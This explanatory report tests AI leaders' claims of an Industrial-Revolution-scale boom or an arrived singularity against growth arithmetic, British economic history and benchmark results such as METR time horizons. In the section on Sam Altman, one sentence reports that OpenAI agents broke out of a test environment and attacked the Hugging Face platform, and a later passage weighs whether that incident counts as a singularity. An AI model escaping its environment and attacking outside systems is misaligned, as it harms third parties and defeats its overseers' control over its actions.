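# Can claims that AI will outdo the Industrial Revolution, or that the singularity has arrived, be checked against evidence?

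## The claims and the terms needed to judge them

The Industrial Revolution was the change, starting in Britain in the late eighteenth century, from hand work and muscle power to factories, coal and steam. It ended a very long period when living standards had hardly risen. Since 2025 the heads of several artificial intelligence companies have predicted that AI will bring a larger change much faster. Some have gone further and said that the singularity has arrived, a supposed point when machine intelligence drives progress too fast for people to foresee or follow. They have made these claims in interviews, podcasts, blog posts and speeches, often changing the wording from one month to the next, which changes what evidence is relevant.

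### Who said what, and when

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution comes mainly from Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*, quoted him as telling The Guardian in August 2025 that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". He was explaining why he called himself a cautious optimist, and added that people would get it right if they had the time.

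On the 20VC podcast in April 2026, DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis compared the Industrial Revolution with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work people can do. He said he sometimes quantified AGI as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", unfolding over a decade instead of a century, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. In the same interview, he called AI "a bit overhyped" for the coming year but underrated over the next ten years.

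A month later, on 19 May 2026, Hassabis closed the keynote of Google's developer conference by saying that people would look back and realize "that we were standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Reece, 2026). He told Albergotti (2026) that he and his colleagues had "debated back and forth" about the line. At Stanford that week, he explained that he meant the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in 2030, give or take a year. He also multiplied his two factors of ten to get "a hundred X" and said this was probably an underestimate (McDowell, 2026).

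Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, went from predicting rapid growth to saying the singularity had arrived within two weeks. On 24 December 2025 he posted that "double-digit growth is coming within 12 to 18 months" and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years, ForkLog reported. By 7 January 2026 he had told the Moonshots podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", in the same week that xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, according to LaPresse. He made a milder claim at the end of January, when he responded to Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post to one another, by writing "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026).

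Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had made a milder version of this claim in June 2025. In his blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing returns. But he also wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways. In July 2026, he made the claim without these qualifications, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" on the Relentless podcast. Days earlier, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the two events together.

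On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the Bangkok meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He said "The singularity is here" after the more careful statement that "this year we have gained convincing evidence that it has now begun" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

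Large claims also come from outside the companies. On 13 July 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a four-sentence statement with more than 200 signatures, 16 of them from Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later nearly 2,000 people had signed. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reprinted the full statement, which opens, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The signers then write that this "could" drive a transformation of the economy "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame".

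The economists make the same comparison as Hassabis, but without his multiplier and with "may" and "could" where he has "going to be". Axios thought the organizers won such broad agreement by keeping the text "tight and vague", and the list of names supports this. Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed because he wants to steer AI away from displacing workers, which doesn't commit him to any particular growth rate. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, who mocked the statement, granted that AI "might have big effects" and objected only to the call for policymakers to act before they know what they are doing. The signatures show that many economists think a change on this scale is possible, but give little indication of how likely they think it is. The group also has some ties to the industry. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, and Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action*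 lists Clark and OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, among the signers.

### Three kinds of claim

Hassabis's 2026 version of the comparison is a forecast conditional on AGI. By his own account AGI does not exist yet, so ordinary growth figures in 2026 do not refute him. His complaint at Stanford about economists who ask "Where's it coming in the GDP?" is therefore partly fair for this kind of claim. Researchers can already check whether AGI is getting closer by testing AI systems. They can also check whether AGI would plausibly cause a vast economic change by using growth models, history and evidence from the few occupations where AI already does much of the work. The forecast's weakness is that if the growth fails to come, a defender can always reply that real AGI has not come either, unless somebody set a test for AGI beforehand.

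An unconditional forecast cannot be defended by saying that its condition was not met. Musk's forecast that double-digit growth will arrive between late December 2026 and late June 2027 can be checked against national statistics. Such forecasts also leave a track record. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. In January 2026, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI could surpass human intelligence as early as that year, according to Umeh (2026) in *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026*. Altman's forecast was more accurate. He wrote in 2025 that systems able to find novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that year AI systems supplied core insights for long-open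 problems in mathematics. The Guardian version of Hassabis's comparison, read on its own, is also unconditional, since he said the change was going to be ten times bigger.

Any evidence for a claim about the present must already exist, so the dispute shifts to definitions. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face attack did not amount to a singularity because the AI agents had not set their own goals and could not sustain themselves. That test is sensible, but nothing in Altman's remark commits him to it. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives had defined the word. This was slightly too sweeping, because Hassabis had said in May what he meant by it. Clark has since defined it too, in *Import AI 480*, as the period when scientific and technological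 progress outruns people's ability to make sense of it. A world could meet that definition while its economy grew at 2% a year. Musk and Clark also both use the qualifier "early stages", which makes their claims even harder to check, since an early stage may involve little visible change.

The line about the foothills describes the present as people will see it about ten years later, so nobody can settle it before the mid-2030s. Marcus rightly called that wording "safer".

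### What a claim needs before evidence can count against it

A claim is open to refutation when it specifies four things. The first is a measured outcome, a quantity that a third party can look up. The second is a baseline, the value that quantity would have had otherwise, because the American economy grows in most years even without AI. The third is a date, because without one a failed prediction can always be described as delayed. The fourth is any condition on which the claim depends, stated precisely enough for others to tell whether it has been met.

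| Claim | Measured outcome | Baseline | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, August 2025: ten times bigger, maybe ten times faster | Missing | Industrial Revolution, no figure | Missing | Missing |
| Hassabis, April and May 2026: the same, over a decade | Missing ("impact") | Industrial Revolution, no figure | A decade from about 2030 | AGI |
| Hassabis, May 2026: foothills of the singularity | Missing | Missing | About 2036, looking back | None stated |
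| Musk, December 2025: double-digit growth | US GDP growth of 10% or more | Missing | December 2026 to June 2027 | None |
| Musk and Altman, 2026: we are in the singularity | Missing | Missing | Now | None needed |
| Clark, October 2026: the singularity has begun | Progress outrunning understanding, no gauge | Missing | 2026 | None needed |
| Clark, October 2026: US GDP of $44 trillion | GDP | $33.5 trillion | 2030 | AI works alone on a broad range of tasks and spreads quickly |
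| Economists, July 2026: larger than the Industrial Revolution | Missing ("transformation") | Industrial Revolution, no figure | Ten years for the AI, none for the economy | Radically more powerful AI |

The US economy had just grown at an annualized 4.3% in the third quarter of 2025, Stocktwits' *World's Richest Person Elon Musk Sees Double-Digit US Growth Within 18 Months* notes. Musk's forecast is almost specific enough to check, but he did not say whether he meant growth over a full year or growth in one strong quarter, scaled up to a yearly rate. The two can differ greatly. In the third quarter of 2020, the annualized rate exceeded 30% because businesses were reopening after the first pandemic shutdowns. Without a baseline, a similar rebound would count as fulfilling the forecast.

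The one claim with all four parts is a sentence in the middle of Clark's lecture that drew less notice than his opening. It rests on a model with three scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026. In these scenarios, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% larger than it would be without AI, depending on whether AI does 4%, 12% or nearly a third of the economy's tasks, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The $44 trillion figure comes from the top scenario. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the lecture, gives the baseline as $33.5 trillion at 2025 prices, with growth of about 2% a year. Anthropic warns in its interactive tool that the scenarios leave out business cycles, policy responses and possible shortfalls in demand, Fortune (2026) reported. Clark gave no probability that the condition would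 hold, so a GDP of $36 trillion in 2030 would show that the top scenario had not happened, but not that he had been wrong.

### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces in a period, and statisticians adjust its growth for rising prices. GDP largely leaves out things that people get free. DeepMind gave away the predicted structures of 200 million proteins, which three million researchers use by Hassabis's count, but GDP includes only what they later make and sell. GDP includes construction immediately, so a new data center adds to it before any model running there has done useful work.

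The level of GDP is also easy to confuse with its growth rate. 新智元 gave 15.4% both as the extra GDP in Anthropic's top scenario and as the yearly growth rate around 2030, while its own multiplication gave 32% extra GDP. According to The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy*, Musk told a G20 meeting that AI would add 20–30% to global economic growth, equivalent to $20–30 trillion. Those dollar figures make sense only if the percentage refers to the size of the world economy, and he gave no year. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* makes a similar mistake by equating this with growth of 100% a year. Two doublings in a decade would take only about 15% a year, the top of the 10–15% range that Amodei has suggested.

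Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It comes closer than GDP to what AI is supposed to change, because GDP also rises when more people work. But it goes up whenever workers get more equipment, whether or not anyone has learned to do things better. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of growth left over after subtracting the contributions of extra capital and extra labor:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labor's share of income × growth in hours)

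Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, and capital earns 40% of income. Labor productivity then grows by about 2%. TFP grows by 3 − (0.4 × 3) − (0.6 × 1) = 1.2%, and the other 0.8 points of labor productivity growth come from more capital per hour. A boom in data centers can therefore raise labor productivity with no gain in TFP. Because TFP growth is calculated as what remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor from output growth, it includes any errors in measuring them.

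A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Hassabis calls AI "maybe the general purpose technology". The label implies that AI's effect will eventually be large but may be slow to arrive. Factories, for example, had to be rebuilt around the electric motor before they gained much from it.

AGI is the least settled of these terms. In a 2025 interview quoted by PC Gamer, Hassabis described it as a system that "exhibits all the cognitive capabilities humans have". Musk defines it as AI smarter than any one human. Both definitions leave open who decides whether a system qualifies. Marcus has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage that depends on ten specific tasks, and in mid-2026 Marcus estimated that AI could do at most two of them. One may dispute his choice of tasks or his count, but evidence can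 show whether AI can do each task, and conditional forecasts need a list like this.

### From capability to growth

Most of Clark's evidence for the singularity is test scores and mathematical discoveries, while his $44 trillion is a figure for national output. The scores and discoveries are evidence of what AI systems can do. The effect on national output also depends on how far people and firms use those systems, whether that use yields more or better output per hour, and whether the gains are large and widespread enough to raise the growth of a whole economy.

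The chain can break at any link. A firm may leave a capable system idle because nobody has redesigned the work around it or decided when to trust it. Axios expected such delays even if progress inside the laboratories were explosive. Heavy use may save hours on tasks that were not limiting output. Clark told the IMF that "an avalanche of new proposed drugs is of little use" if laboratories and clinics can test only a handful. A big gain in one industry, such as software, moves national figures only in proportion to that industry's size, unless it spills over into others. AI could also speed up AI research, which would raise capability again and restart the chain. The forecasts of 10% growth and more depend heavily on this feedback, or on AI taking over a large share of all work within a few years.

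## What ten Industrial Revolutions in a decade would mean in numbers

Hassabis attached no figure to the Industrial Revolution, but economic historians have measured it for Britain, where it began and where the records are unusually good. Based on their measurements, his claim implies growth of anywhere from about 5% a year to 60% or more, depending on what the "ten times" multiplies.

### How large and how fast it was

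British GDP per head grew 0.44% a year between the 1750s and the 1800s and 0.74% a year between the 1800s and the 1850s, according to Broadberry (2022) in *British Economic Growth and Development*. That compounds to about 80% over the century. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) puts the rise in GDP per worker from 1770 to 1860 at 64%. A modern economy growing at 2% a year gains 80% in thirty years.

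English income per head had grown faster than this before, by 0.76% a year in the half-century after the Black Death and by 0.82% a year in the late seventeenth century. But the population was shrinking in both periods, which left more land and capital for each person. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the British population grew by 1.34% a year and income per head still rose, and total output grew about fivefold over the whole century.

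The effect also looks larger when compared with what would otherwise have happened. Crafts calculates that if wages had responded to population as they did in earlier times, population growth up to 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25%. Instead, wages rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820, leaving them about 50% higher than they would have been under the earlier pattern.

Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, breaks the growth down by period (all figures are % a year):

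| Period | Output | Output per hour worked | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 |

Historians once thought growth was much faster. In 1981 Charles Feinstein put TFP growth at 1.3% a year for 1801–1830, about seven times the figure in the table. He relied on output estimates by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who overstated growth because they used an unsuitable price index to adjust national income for inflation. Crafts and Knick Harley lowered those estimates in 1992. In 2015 Broadberry and his co-authors re-estimated output from farm accounts, industrial production and trade records, and found slightly slower growth still for the first three decades of the nineteenth century.

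Feinstein also counted workers, because he had no series for hours. Before 1800 total hours grew faster than his count of workers, so productivity growth is even lower when measured per hour. Crafts warns that the data on hours are not very reliable. With a rival series, output per hour would have fallen between 1760 and 1800.

Smaller differences come from method. In the 2020 paper, Crafts treats land as a separate input and calculates TFP growth in two ways. Subtracting input growth from output growth gives 0.38% a year for 1800–1830. Adding up the growth of wages, profits and rents, each weighted by its share of income, gives 0.54%. Both are well below Feinstein's 1.3%. With perfect data the two results would be equal, so the gap between them is a rough guide to the error.

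The growth was unusual because it continued. Chaining Broadberry's growth rates from the 1750s to 2018 shows that British income per head rose about thirteenfold. "The Industrial Revolution" can therefore mean a gain of 60–80% in its first century or the whole thirteenfold rise that followed from it, and the size of "ten Industrial Revolutions" depends heavily on which is meant.

### Why growth was slow, and what steam added

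The famous inventions changed a small part of the economy. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of British workers even in 1851, while farming and most services other than transport worked much as before.

Steam power spread slowly too. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much it added to the growth of labor productivity, counting both the extra steam engines and railways per worker and the falling cost of what they supplied. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Steam then added:

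- 0.01 percentage points a year in 1760–1800
- 0.02 in 1800–1830
- 0.20 in 1830–1850
- 0.38 in 1850–1870, of which railways accounted for 0.26
- 0.21 in 1870–1910

Over the 150 years, this sums to about 21 points. Crafts later raised the estimated peak slightly, to 0.41 points a year. In both estimates, the peak came about 80 years or more after Watt's patent.

The delay came mostly from cost. For the same work, engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal, Watt's burned 12.5, and a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5. High pressure needed better boilers, and until after 1850 engineers lacked the theory of heat to explain why it saved so much coal. In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Water wheels supplied as much power as steam engines until 1830. As late as 1870, mining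 and cotton used almost half of all steam power.

These estimates leave out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible elsewhere without anyone paying for them. Crafts considers them negligible before 1850 but perhaps important afterwards, when better engines helped factories to cluster in cities. The later figures may therefore be too low, but correcting them would strengthen the finding that steam's main effect came late. American firms got more from computing and telecommunications than these estimates show for steam, 0.68 percentage points a year in 1974–1990, although part of the difference comes from how US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality.

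AI is a technology, so steam power may be a fairer comparison than the whole Industrial Revolution. Ten times steam's contribution in its best two decades would raise annual productivity growth by about 4 percentage points, but ten times its contribution in the decades after Watt's patent would raise it by only 0.1 points, too little to detect in national statistics.

### From levels to growth rates

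To turn a change in level into a yearly growth rate, one divides the final level by the starting level, takes the root for the number of years and subtracts one:

growth rate = (final level ÷ starting level)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

Doubling in 15 years takes growth of 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7% a year. A tenfold rise in 15 years takes 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the rise a hundredfold. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), advise people to ask first how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. This is good advice because 10% a year sounds like a strong boom but would make a country about four times as rich in 15 years.

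After a slow start, growth would have to be much faster in the later years. A sevenfold rise in ten years requires growth of 21% a year if growth jumps to that rate at once. If growth stays at 2% for the first three years, it must average about 31% a year over the remaining seven.

### What "ten times" could multiply

Hassabis speaks of "a decade instead of a century", so he has a period of about a hundred years in mind. If income per head rose by 60% in that century, a round figure slightly below the historians' estimates, it grew by 0.47% a year. The table applies different readings of his sentence to that rise and, for comparison, to the thirteenfold rise over the 260 years since about 1760.

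| Reading, over ten years | From a 60% rise in a century | From a 13-fold rise in 260 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the yearly growth rate | 4.7% a year (1.6-fold) | 10% a year (2.6-fold) |
| The whole gain once | 4.8% a year (1.6-fold) | 29% a year (13-fold) |
| Ten times the percentage gain | 21% a year (7-fold) | 62% a year (121-fold) |
| A hundred times the yearly growth rate | 47% a year (47-fold) | 99% a year (nearly 1,000-fold) |
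| Ten such rises, one after another | 60% a year (110-fold) | 1,200% a year (138 billion-fold) |

Ten successive income gains of 60% add up to far more than a single gain ten times as large. A single gain of 600% makes income seven times as high, while ten gains of 60% compound to make it 1.6^10, or about 110, times as high. Someone earning $50,000 would end the decade on $350,000 in the first case and $5.5 million in the second. If only one Industrial Revolution took place in those ten years, the same person would end up earning $80,000.

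The sevenfold rise fits Hassabis's words best because it makes the century's gain ten times as large and fits it into a decade. It also matches his figure of "a hundred X", since a gain of 600% in ten years averages 60 percentage points a year, a hundred times the Industrial Revolution's 0.6. With Broadberry's 80% as the starting figure, the rise becomes ninefold and the growth rate 25% a year. The readings near 5% a year apply only one of his two factors of ten, so anyone who falls back on them to defend the claim gives up most of it.

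The answer changes again if we use total output instead of output per head. British output grew about fivefold in the century because the population grew so much. Repeating that in a decade would take growth of 18% a year, and ten times the gain would take about 45%. But AI will not multiply the number of people in a decade, so income per head is the better basis. The thirteenfold rise is also a poor basis, because it took much longer than the century Hassabis named, and ten such rises in a row give a number too large for anyone to have meant.

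### The published forecasts on the same scale

Moll and Imas collected several growth forecasts by people in the AI industry. Amodei, who runs one of the leading AI companies, forecasts 10–15% a year, which would make an economy 2.6 to 4 times as large after ten years. That is more than one Industrial Revolution but well short of ten, so his forecast falls below the most natural reading of Hassabis's sentence.

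Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". At 30% a year, an economy grows almost fourteenfold in ten years, about as much as British income per head has grown since the 1750s. Of the published forecasts, this one is the closest to Hassabis's claim, though slightly higher.

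Moll and Imas read Sholto Douglas's "economic doublings" as one doubling a year, which would make the economy 1,024 times as large after a decade. Only the most extreme rows of the table reach that size. His words would also fit two doublings in the whole decade, or growth of about 15% a year. These readings are so far apart that his advice to expect doublings is almost uninformative until he says how many.

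Moll and Imas doubt that AI will bring double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline. That is roughly the rate needed to fit one Industrial Revolution into a decade. These sceptics accept a change about as large as the original and about ten times as fast, but reject the further factor of ten. Countries catching up with a richer one have grown this fast before. Crafts reports that output per hour grew by 4.8% a year in France and 5.8% in West Germany between 1950 and 1973. Whether AI could bring such growth to a country with no richer one to catch up with, or push growth higher still, depends on the growth models discussed later.

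### Wages

Output can grow for decades before most workers gain much from it. The economic historian Robert Allen coined the phrase "Engels' pause" in 2009 for the early decades of the nineteenth century, when British output rose while wages lagged. Friedrich Engels had accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* popularized figures showing that output per worker rose 46% from 1780 to 1840 while real wages rose 12%.

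Crafts found that the gap was smaller. The method behind the 46% gives 39% when correctly applied, and wages rose by 18% when adjusted with Allen's own cost-of-living index. On newer output data, GDP per worker rose by 44% between 1770 and 1840 and real earnings by 27%. Both rose slowly until 1820. Earnings then fell behind for about two decades but had almost caught up by 1850.

The two historians disagree more sharply about workers' share of national income. In Allen's estimates it fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while in Crafts's it rose to 60%. The difference comes largely from the prices used to adjust wages. Allen used the prices of what workers bought, and Crafts used the prices of what Britain produced, which fell faster because exports such as cotton cloth became cheap. Allen's choice is right for measuring living standards, but Crafts's is correct for measuring the workers'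 share, because wages and output must be adjusted by the same prices. Allen did not have the price data to do this. Profits did rise from 17% to 31% of national income between 1770 and 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners.

These averages don't show what happened to particular trades. Handloom weavers earned 276 old pence a week in 1805, when mechanical spinning had made yarn plentiful. By 1830 the power loom had helped push their pay down to 75 pence, its 1770 level. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. At ten times the speed, the 25-year collapse in their pay would take two and a half years. A sevenfold rise in GDP per head could therefore come with several bad years for many workers. If "impact" means what happens to ordinary people, it has to be measured in wages as well as output.

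### Work, health and other effects

The Industrial Revolution also changed the work people did. Farming's share of British workers fell from 37% in 1759 to 24% in 1841, according to Broadberry, while industry's rose from 34% to 46%. The same shift at ten times the speed would move about one in eight of all workers out of one sector within eight years. But the number of British farm workers grew in those decades. Farming's share fell because a growing population found its new jobs elsewhere, so farm workers did not have to change trades in mid-career. Eight years is too short for a new generation to do most of the adjusting. The shift also could not be ten times as large, because farming's share would have to fall by 130 percentage points.

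Health is closer to what Hassabis usually talks about. In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he repeats the comparison as "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed" and goes straight on to drug discovery, clean energy and new materials. McDowell reports that he said at Stanford that his field had to stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and "actually cure cancer". He also wants to cut drug discovery from years to months.

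Researchers could track both aims by measuring death rates for specific cancers and the time from choosing a biological target to having a drug ready for trials. Neither measure has an obvious counterpart from 1760–1860 to multiply by ten. The evidence will also come late. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Hassabis runs alongside DeepMind, planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

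Some researchers object to using GDP to measure AI's impact. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met. Economists dispute that, but the paper also cites a review of studies on AI and wellbeing, about half of which took a positive view and half a negative one. The positive studies mostly concerned income, cognitive abilities and health, and the negative ones inequality, social relationships and employment. An impact ten times that of the Industrial Revolution could therefore include ten times as much harm.

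Hassabis's essay also predicts "enormous productivity gains and economic growth", so he cannot easily switch to these other measures if the growth fails to come.

### What can be tested, and by when

Anyone can check every growth rate in the table against national statistics after choosing a country and a start date. Hassabis starts the decade when AGI arrives, which in May 2026 he expected in 2030, give or take a year. By October he was telling The Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away, as 澎湃新闻 reported. On those forecasts, the decade would end between late 2038 and 2041. If AGI has not arrived by then, the economic forecast will remain untested, although his AGI forecast will have failed.

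The lowest reading would take the longest to check, because 4.8% a year is not far above ordinary growth. After five years, income per head would be 26% higher, compared with 10% at the usual 2% a year. One good year could not explain that gap, though recovery from a deep recession could explain part of it. A sevenfold rise would show much sooner, because growth of 21% in even one year would be unmistakable in a rich country.

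Other versions of the claim, including the one Hassabis gave The Guardian in 2025 and the "new age for humanity" in his essay, have no date by which they could be proved wrong. His comparison also doesn't specify how AI will change where people live. The Industrial Revolution drew people from villages into towns, but AI might concentrate them further or spread them out, and either result would count as a large impact.

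A public bet will provide an early test of the larger growth rates. Moll and Imas have wagered that US GDP per head, adjusted for inflation, will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. A win for them would rule out yearly doublings before 2034 and make the sevenfold rise much harder to reach. If the decade began in 2029 and growth stayed just under 15% for five years, it would have to average about 28% a year over the other five. Moll and Imas could still win if Amodei's 10–15% came true, and a win would not be evidence against one Industrial Revolution in a decade.

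## What capability tests show, and what they leave out

Since 2025, AI systems have improved very quickly on the hardest benchmarks researchers have set them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. These tests are the best evidence on whether AGI, which Hassabis's forecast depends on, is getting closer, but they are a much poorer guide to economic growth. The leading models now score close to 100% on research-level mathematics problems, yet in July 2026 the best model tested on paid freelance projects failed more than four out of five of them.

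### From almost nothing to nearly full marks

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

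ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small game-like worlds without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every world and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

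Both of Astra's scores are a large advance in eight months. The 30-point gap between them comes from the software around the model, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. A company that buys access to a model may therefore get much less out of it than the best published score suggests.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A test scored as a percentage can't show further progress once AI systems reach the maximum score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with no upper limit. It pays skilled programmers and engineers to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Then it gives AI agents six attempts at each task and fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at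 which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

For a task that takes a person time t, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

METR (2026) calculates the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours if β is 1, and about 38 minutes if β is 0.5. An agent can therefore have a long horizon at 50% but a short one at the reliability most employers would want.

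GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 50 minutes, according to a review on emptysqua.re. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, gave about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by early 2026 the figure was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. In November, METR's estimates reached about a working week, or 40 hours, for models including GPT-6 Astra (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The increase from two seconds to 40 hours is about 16 doublings.

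In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Progress was near the top of her range. According to the 2025 paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days when it enlarged its set of tasks in January. Faisal gives 3.6 months, about 110 days, for the November update.

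The individual horizons are less certain than the trend. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer tasks. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

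Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always make tasks harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That makes the recent gains more impressive than the earlier ones, but it also means that a straight line on METR's chart includes both easier and harder increases in task length.

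### New results in mathematics and science

AI systems have also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Many other results in computer science assumed it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation produced by AI, with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found with no human input.

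On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found a counterexample and the formal version passed computer proof checkers.

In biology, about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that the system's function was unknown in early October. A former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen called the discovery essentially the same as an unpublished finding by a team there. Biologists still have to find out in the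 laboratory what the system does and whether anyone can use it, whereas a proof is finished once a checker accepts it.

### Why a high score may have little economic effect

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can score. The people METR times on these tasks have no background knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares an 8-hour task with what a new hire or outside contractor could do in a day, and warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score.

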